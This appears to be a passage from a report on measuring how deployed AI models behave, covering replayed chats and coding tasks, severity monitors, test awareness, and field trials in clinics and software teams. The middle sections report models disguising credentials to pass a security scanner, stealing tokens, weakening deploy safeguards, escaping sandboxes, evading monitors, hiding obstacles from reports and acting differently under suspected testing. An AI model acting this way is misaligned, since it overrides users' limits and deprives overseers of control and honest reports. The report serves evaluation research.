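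The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team later ran its audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before launch. It was the only significant new misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT that the team knows of from these releases. Finding one fairly common fault in hindsight is encouraging but limited evidence that the audit would find others. An audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found nothing new, although the team's conclusion relies on the assumption that the audit would always catch a fault that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

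The simulation greatly underestimated how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It gave a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the observed rate was 35.2. The forecast was 21 times too low and wrongly predicted a decrease. This error does not affect the score of 12 out of 13, because the hard prompts do not cover calculator hacking.

To find out where such errors come from, the team ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own live conversations. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

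forecast / observed = (GPT-5.4 on old openings / GPT-5.4 on its own openings) × (GPT-5.4 on its own openings / observed)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed traffic, since only the openings differ. The second measures the effect of the test environment, since the model and traffic are the same and only the conditions differ. One ratio can be too high and the other too low, so a forecast may be accurate only because the two errors cancel out.

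Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the environment had matched the live service perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic therefore accounts for at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the environment accounts for at least a factor of 8. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, a problem it says it has since fixed.

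Tools are harder to reproduce. A web search returns different pages a month later, and a model that can send messages or delete files could do real damage during a test. Coding agents depend on tools far more than chatbots do. When OpenAI replays coding tasks, it now has another model imitate the tools' responses. A later section covers this method.

Traffic also changes while a model is live. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this came from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as changes to the models' standing instructions. The team had used openings from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have worked better. Even recent conversations don't include the requests people will make once a new feature or a much more capable model gives them new uses.

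### Whether the model knows it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than with users. OpenAI's o3 occasionally reasoned "This looks like a test of alignment", and this affected how often it misbehaved. In March 2026, OpenAI traced this reasoning to a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. During that part, the share of safety tests in which the model reasoned about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no safety tests.

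OpenAI also describes a broader behavior that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it might be graded or monitored when nothing in the task brings this up. A model can do this without deciding whether it is being tested. It may follow a rule only because it reasons that a monitor would probably catch a violation.

Williams and colleagues measured both habits in GPT-5.2. As a direct check, they also had a separate copy of the model classify each finished conversation as real use or a test. They applied all three measures to real conversations, simulated ones and several traditional evaluations.

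| Material | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Coding, maths and research tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The tests were recognizable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model misclassified as tests were mostly from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

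These results are strong evidence that GPT-5.2 could not easily distinguish replayed chats from real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, a different model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that they do not sound like its own writing. The comparison also provides little evidence about the hard prompts. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations use real traffic too and are not easily recognized as tests, so the large gap in the table shows an advantage only over artificial tests.

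### Forecasts in system cards

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI used this method by having the model answer the openings of GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI estimated that graders would mark about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns, or one in 1,800, as potential harassment. The estimate excludes the other safeguards in the live service, which block some replies, so OpenAI expected a lower rate there.

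OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It found the bias by running GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own traffic and comparing the simulated rates with the live ones. If the estimated harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 were off by the median error, a factor of 1.5, the true rate would be about 37 or 84 per 100,000.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts was not feasible because the simulation software had changed too much since April. So the last of the five steps, which holds OpenAI accountable for its forecasts, was missing for GPT-5.5. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards.

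OpenAI forecast 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new series, less than a sixth of April's figure for GPT-5.5. But when it ran both models through the new simulation, it found no significant change in harassment. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in the measurement or the traffic, so comparing the two system cards would give a false impression of progress.

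OpenAI now forecasts changes by comparing two simulations, which removes any error that affects both models equally. It forecast that sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. It also expected GPT-5.6 Sol to hide uncertainty 10% less often and to misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI called a change significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories, so some of these four changes may be due to chance.

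The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some error is unavoidable when a fault is rare. If a perfect simulation and the live sample contain k₁ and k₂ cases in equally large samples, their ratio will fall within a factor of

exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

about 90% of the time. For 20 cases in each, that is a factor of 1.7, and for 200 it is 1.2. OpenAI found that most of its errors for harmful content were within this range, while several for misaligned behaviour were too large to be luck.

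OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 Sol simulation. However, the previous version of the simulation software underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, so only a count from live conversations can show whether the fault is gone.

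## Measuring agents that act through tools

Replaying a chat is safe because the unreleased model only writes a reply that no user receives. An agent also uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's payment software, that can change things outside the conversation. To forecast how an agent will behave, a developer has to let it use these tools without changing anything real.

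### Why actions are harder to test

Suppose the shop connects its assistant to its payment software. Staff can refuse to honour a false promise the assistant makes in a chat, but if it issues a refund, the money is gone before anyone reviews the conversation.

The shop can't simply rerun the task with a new assistant. The order is now marked as refunded, so the new assistant would face a different situation, and with access to the live software it might refund the customer a second time. Coding agents pose the same problem on a larger scale. Williams and colleagues note that it can be infeasible to rebuild every file and service as it was during the original task.

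A coding agent may also make hundreds of tool calls in one task, so a fault that rarely occurs in a single call can be common over the whole task. If each call has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious damage, a task with 300 calls has about a 3% chance of serious damage.

Checking tool calls one at a time can miss a fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experimental model that noticed, while working on a problem, that other systems had submitted private solutions. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers, and when a security scanner blocked the attempt, it disguised its credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome. A grader therefore needs the full record of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and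 their results.

### Imitating the tools

Williams and colleagues replace the live systems with a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the response each tool would have given. If a shop's AI assistant called a tool to issue a refund, the simulator would return a confirmation and no money would move. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each task, and another copy of GPT-5.4 imitated the tools with the help of four aids.

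| Aid | How the simulator uses it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeats the recorded result for an identical call and adapts it for a similar one | Helps less if the new model takes a very different route |
| A copy of the code as it stood at the time | Runs commands in an isolated container and returns the real output | Works only for commands that need nothing outside the copy |
| A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations | Looks up what a tool usually returns | Shows a typical response, which may not fit this call |
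| Read-only access to network services | Checks what a request would probably have returned | The service may have changed since the original task |

The original run is also useful because it records failures, such as a brief service outage. Models often misbehave when tools fail unexpectedly, so a simulator whose tools always worked would make a model look safer than it is.

To measure realism, the team showed a judge, again GPT-5.4, the start of a task and two versions of its last turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

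These percentages are easier to interpret as the share of pairs in which the judge could tell the difference. If it recognises the real run in a share *a* of pairs and guesses in the rest, then

share of pairs in which it picks the real run = a + (1 − a)/2

On this assumption, the judge could tell the runs apart in about 77% of pairs without the aids and 1% with them.

GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the judge may have overlooked the simulator's mistakes. The team tried to reduce this risk by alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds. More convincingly, when GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in its real work, which are the rates a developer wants to forecast.

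The simulator is probably least reliable when a new model takes an action that no earlier model took, because the original run and the database then contain little to base a response on. The sample also covers only tasks whose code the team could restore. An agent that mainly sends emails and changes customer accounts would be harder to simulate.

### Rating how serious a fault is

A single count of faults would not distinguish a coding agent that exaggerates its success from one that deletes a customer's database. OpenAI's monitor for Codex therefore assigns each case a category and a severity from 0 to 4.

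Most faults are low in severity, such as overstating confidence or claiming more success than the agent achieved. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking, turning off a monitoring system and uploading sensitive files to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that the monitor judges to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor has assigned this rating only in false alarms or in artificial tests of the monitor itself.

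Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI used this scale to compare it with GPT-5.4 on replayed internal tasks. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, but nearly all of the increase was in low-severity misbehavior. Both models reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached severity 4.

The team then sorted the flagged runs by what the user had asked for and what the model had done wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Three patterns had become significantly more common with GPT-5.5: treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on which code it could change, and taking action when the user had only asked a question. Descriptions like these give developers a better idea of what to fix than a rise in an overall rate does.

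### How many severe cases the monitor catches

OpenAI measured the monitor's recall on 21 real internal runs that staff had labelled as severity 3. The monitor rated each run ten times, and 97.6% of the ratings (about 205 out of 210) were 3 or higher. On two artificial test sets, its recall was 99.1% and 100%.

Repeating the ratings shows how consistent the monitor is, but the sample is still 21 runs, not 210. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could have a true recall as low as 87%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval. Known cases may also be easier to catch than average. When OpenAI tried 63 borderline cases, the monitor rated only 69% of them 3 or higher, although it rated 98.2% of them 2 or higher.

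Misbehaviour is harder to catch when it falls outside the known categories listed in the monitor's prompt. To test this, OpenAI took labelled cases, removed each case's category from the prompt (or nearly all the detail about it) and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3 or higher.

That difference matters because OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. More often than not, a severe new fault would be rated among the milder cases, which are far more numerous. In the later study of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the monitor gave one task in seven a rating of 1 or 2. OpenAI said in April that it was developing extra stages to find unusual cases at these lower levels.

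Low recall matters less if the aim is only to discover that a fault exists. If a monitor rates 40% of new severe cases correctly and its misses are independent, it will miss all five of five cases only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that rates one case of a new fault wrongly will probably make the same mistake on the next.

### GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks

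OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later study that used simulated tools to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Before releasing Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Each model produced a new last turn for every task, so both started from the same requests and files.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks rated severity 3 or higher | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
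| Tasks rated severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Astra had 53% fewer severe flags. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags were independent, two equally well-behaved models would differ this much in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such studies. But the counts are small, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra also had fewer flags for deception, hiding uncertainty and moving data where it should not go, but more for searching for credentials.

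In most of the severe cases, the model went too far to finish a job. One employee asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from the running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another task, a user asked for an emergency release from a particular branch. A safeguard allowed new code to go live only from the main branch, so Astra changed the safeguard and tried to deploy from the user's branch, although the user had not asked it to weaken the safeguard.

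OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and to a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks could encourage both, but the study did not test this.

The absolute rates are even harder to compare across system cards than the rates for chats. Sol's 0.135% is more than 13 times the 0.01% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 in April, but OpenAI had meanwhile expanded the monitor's list from six categories to 11, and the tasks were different. False alarms also inflate the rates. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000, it would produce about 27 severe flags. If both models had similar numbers of false alarms, the real gap would be wider than the measured 53%.

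OpenAI recommends using the result as a sign of risk inside the company, since outside users bring different tasks. Ordinary tasks also rarely give a model occasion to do something drastic. A separate test used deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions in workplace software. Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of tasks, and Sol did so in 18.8%. When OpenAI added the standard rules about when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. Sol's rate fell by more than half without retraining, so an agent test can be badly misleading if it leaves out the live product's instructions.

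### Whether Astra suspected a test

The 9.6% rate of test awareness in the table is the strongest reason to doubt the fall in severe flags. In the employees' original work, the models' reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 0.76% of tasks. If Astra behaved well because it suspected a test, it may behave worse in real use.

Written suspicion alone probably can't explain the result. Astra expressed suspicion in writing in about 5,200 tasks. To account for the whole gap of 39 flags, it would have to be hiding severe misbehaviour in 0.75% of those tasks, about 11 times its rate in the other tasks.

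OpenAI checked this more directly by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. In the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so the gap did not shrink. OpenAI also argues that 0.76% is a poor benchmark because several different models did the original work, and it considers the realism test more informative. In that test, a judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. By the earlier formula, the judge could tell the two apart in about 15% of pairs.

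This is a good answer to the suspicion Astra expressed in its reasoning, but it does not address suspicion Astra left out, which thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, believes was common. The realism test does not settle the matter either, because the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may notice flaws that Sol misses. But the judge may have picked out some of Astra's runs only because their style differed from the original models', in which case the simulator is more realistic than 42.6% suggests.

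Suspecting that an environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. The institute warns against relying on that explanation, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had called parts of a real environment simulated and then acted on it.

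OpenAI's monitor detects misbehaviour largely from what the model writes while it works, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 98% of Sol's severe cases, the published counts would mean it caught only about 45% of Astra's. Such a large drop seems unlikely for deleted data or a disabled safeguard, since OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are recognisable without the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle deception. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in adversarial tests that pushed it to do so.

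Astra probably misbehaves less than Sol on ordinary coding tasks, but the study is weak evidence that it misbehaves half as often. Running the same monitor on Astra's real internal work would be a better test, particularly if OpenAI also reported how often Astra suspected it was being tested during that work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the passages thezvi quotes, the new model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, which a user who reads only the final message would struggle to notice.

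### Using the model inside the company first

Replay covers only the last turn of a task, so it can't show what happens when an agent works alone for days. Before releasing such an agent, a developer can give it to a limited number of employees, monitor it closely and be ready to switch it off.

OpenAI did this in 2026 with a general-purpose model designed to work for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment an agent runs in, but this one often looked for a way out.

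A trial inside a company can affect people outside it. In one evaluation, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then followed the contest's instructions and published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The consequences were harmless, even useful, but OpenAI could not have reversed them.

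After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, because losing them had contributed to the incidents. Finally, it built a monitor that tracks the whole run and can pause it until the user has checked what the model is doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It gives no counts, and one of these ratings seems too lenient. When commands stopped responding, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The instruction timed out before it took effect, but it could have destroyed someone's work. A severity scale should record potential harm as well as actual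 harm.

OpenAI restored limited access, and after several weeks it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but the result partly depends on the same monitor detecting any attempt. For Astra, OpenAI made the trial a formal stage. The model had to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then went through a period of restricted access before more employees could use it as a coding agent. Employees are still unusual users because they know the tools well and mostly assign programming and research tasks. A month without incidents inside OpenAI is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a shop's refunds.

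A monitor can detect every incident and still fail to prevent harm if its alerts arrive too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight in that test, but not in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. That alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

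An eighteen-minute delay would still have left time to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, but the shop's assistant could issue hundreds of refunds in that time. The shop can give its monitor time to respond by holding every refund for an hour before sending the money. It can similarly keep deleted files in a recycle bin, but it can't take back an email once the customer has read it.

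## Field trials: whether people do better with the model

An assistant can pass nearly every test described so far and still leave people no better off, because most of those tests examine its outputs or users' reactions to them. A field trial measures outcomes for people who use the model, such as whether a patient recovers or how long a programmer takes to finish a job, and compares them with outcomes for people who don't use it.

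### Good answers and good results

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether she can return her headphones, but doesn't mention that she has opened the box. The assistant correctly says she can return unopened headphones. A grader would mark the answer as right, but she makes a wasted trip to the post office to send back headphones the shop won't accept.

As a rough model, the chance that good advice leads to a good result is

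chance that the user gives the necessary facts × chance that the model's advice is then right × chance that the user follows it

Suppose 80% of users give the model the necessary facts, the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, and 60% of users who get a correct answer follow it. Then 43% of all users get correct advice and follow it. Raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 99% would increase this to 48%, while raising the share of users who follow the advice from 60% to 80% would increase it to 58%. Most benchmarks measure only the model's accuracy, because their questions contain all the necessary facts and nobody has to act on the answers.

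In a randomised study at Oxford by Bean and colleagues, the models did well when they assessed medical cases alone, but members of the public who consulted them did not. A benchmark built from complete case descriptions would not reveal this problem, because real patients often leave out details that a doctor would ask about.

### Three ways to make the comparison

Suppose the shop gives an AI tool to its complaints staff in January. By March, each of them settles 65 cases a week, up from 50 in December. A before-and-after comparison counts all 15 extra cases as the tool's effect, but complaints may be easier to settle once the Christmas returns are over.

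The shop can do better by staggering the introduction, so that half the staff get the tool in January and the rest in April. If the staff who are still waiting also improve, from 50 cases to 60, the estimated effect is

(65 − 50) − (60 − 50) = 5 cases a week

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the tool both groups would have improved equally. The assumption fails if the manager gave the tool first to the keenest staff, who were already improving faster.

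Assigning the tool at random solves that problem. The shop can randomise by staff member or by complaint. If it randomises by complaint, each person works both with and without the tool, so differences between people matter less, but staff may apply what they learned from using the tool to the complaints they handle without it. Randomising by staff member reduces this risk but, like randomising by customer in an A/B test, requires more cases.

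### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but can then ignore its advice.

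*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from then rated the records of 5,666 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and most of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. The table shows how many fewer errors the clinicians with the tool made.

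| Type of error | First month (training only) | Next seven weeks (active coaching) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer (not significant) | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer (not significant) | 12.7% fewer |

At first, clinicians with the tool often ignored it. About 35–40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red warning, much the same as for colleagues whose tool ran silently in the background. Penda then appointed staff at each clinic to coach the others, told clinicians how they ranked among their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

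Coaching probably helped a lot, but the study can't isolate its effect because during the first month Penda also made the tool faster and changed which problems triggered a warning. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap.

The published figures imply a large improvement, with treatment errors falling from about 57% of visits to 49%. However, the physicians judged only the written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping, especially for the patient's history.

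Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the tool's responses that they rated, and everyone in the AI group who answered a survey said the tool improved the quality of the care they gave. The benefit to patients was much less clear. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.23), and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

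### The randomised trial of patients' results

Four days after that study ended, a second trial of a nearly identical tool began at Penda, this time with patient outcomes as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed data from 9,347 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm or a serious error such as a missed diagnosis.

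The trial found no reliable difference in treatment failure, either before or after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585.

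Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the model and judged the advice in 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%. According to the experts, 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A benchmark that scored only the advice would have made the tool look highly effective.

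The experts also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, leads with this finding in its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), but better decisions matter mainly because they should improve patients' health.

Several things may explain why they did not do so measurably. Agweyu's team added no incentives to use the tool, so the trial was closer to ordinary use than Korom's main study period. Many of the clinicians had probably taken part in the earlier study. If some in the new comparison group had learned from the tool during that study, the two groups would have been more alike.

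The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The team chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 33,000 patients, based on the rule of thumb for A/B tests plus the 50% the team added to allow for similarities among each clinician's patients. The team estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that patients benefited, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

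Some benefits might also take longer than 14 days to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how a clinical officer, Njeri, noticed an infant's heart defect with the tool's help. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and began treatment. If Njeri had missed the defect, the child might still have seemed well two weeks later, in which case a trial with this measure would have recorded no failure.

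### Programmers who thought they were faster

Field trials in software may measure how long a person takes to finish a job. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These models were among the best available in early 2025 but are now several generations old.

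The team measured

average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1

Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed they had taken 20% less. Asking them whether the tools helped would therefore have given the wrong answer. Counting lines of code would have too, because they wrote 47% more code per hour of expected task time when AI was allowed.

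The developers' expertise probably left little room for AI to help. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to AI-written code. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often complete the core of such a task, enough to pass a benchmark that checked only the core function, but it usually left out documentation or tests that the projects required.

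The sample was small, at sixteen people, and the programmers chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant also warns that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found signs of improvement with newer tools, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

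METR considers these figures unreliable because the selection of tasks had become much more biased. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some programmers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

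Randomisation does not solve this problem, because it makes the tasks with and without AI comparable but can't make them representative of the programmer's work. Suppose a programmer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. If the programmer submits only the first 70, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%, while the average over all 100 tasks is 21.5%.

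METR thinks its programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* calculates a speedup of about 20% after allowing for missing tasks and programmers. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour AI, so the 20% illustrates how much selection could have lowered the measured speedup and is not a best guess.

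### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code. The study period includes the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

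A before-and-after comparison makes the target look like a success. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues used the fact that developers had started using the tools at different times. In a simplified form, their preferred model is

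log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month effect + β₁ × uses AI + β₂ × log(1 + earlier AI-written lines)

The month effect accounts for anything that changed for everyone at once, such as the new target. β₁ measures the immediate gain from using AI, which was about 12%, and β₂ measures how output grows as a developer uses it more. By April 2026, the developers' accumulated use had brought the total gain to 46%, well short of the raw doubling.

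Even 46% may overstate AI's effect, because productive developers produce more AI-written code and so appear to gain more from experience with the tools. Two other methods, designed for staggered introductions, gave estimated average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. AI probably increased output at this company, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

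The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the study does not measure whether customers got better software. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased faster than those that added features, and the data can't show whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code.

The extra code also strained the reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but gradual damage to the code could take longer to appear. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which does not capture any of these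 effects.

The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was 12% and not statistically significant. That may partly explain why Becker's programmers, who worked on large, mature projects, gained nothing. The comparison is loose because the developers in He's study had newer models and more months of practice, and He's team counted finished work while Becker's team timed tasks chosen in advance. He and colleagues also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, though they may also use AI more in weeks when they have more code to write.

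### Old models and whole products

By the time a field trial is published, its model may be obsolete. Patients in Agweyu's trial visited the clinics between April and July 2025, but the results appeared on 26 June 2026, when GPT-4o was two years old. A newer model might give better advice, so the trial is weak evidence of what a current one could achieve. Its finding that clinicians often ignored good advice is more likely to remain relevant, because people don't automatically follow advice that is more accurate.

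Like A/B tests, these trials measure the effect of a whole product, including the software around the model. Clinicians had to click a button to consult the first version of Penda's tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version checked every visit automatically. None of the trials compared an RLHF-trained model to an otherwise identical model trained without RLHF, so none can show whether RLHF helped or harmed users.

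To find out, Penda could give all its clinicians the same tool and randomly assign them one of two models that differed only in their RLHF training. The choice of model would probably affect patients' results less than having the tool at all. If one model reduced treatment failures from 2% to 1.9%, detecting the change would take more than 900,000 patients by the same calculation. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial would last over two years, and both models would probably be out of use before it ended.

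## Laboratory experiments on whether user approval tracks quality

A trial that large is impractical, but a laboratory experiment with a few dozen people can test the narrower question of whether people approve of a model's answers because the answers are good. Researchers use questions whose answers they already know. RLHF can also teach a model to win undeserved approval, which an A/B test that counts thumbs-up would record as a success.

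Suppose customers ask the shop's assistant 100 questions before RLHF and 100 similar ones afterwards, and it answers half of them correctly each time.

| Answers | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 40 | 42 |
| Correct but not approved | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong but approved | 20 | 33 |
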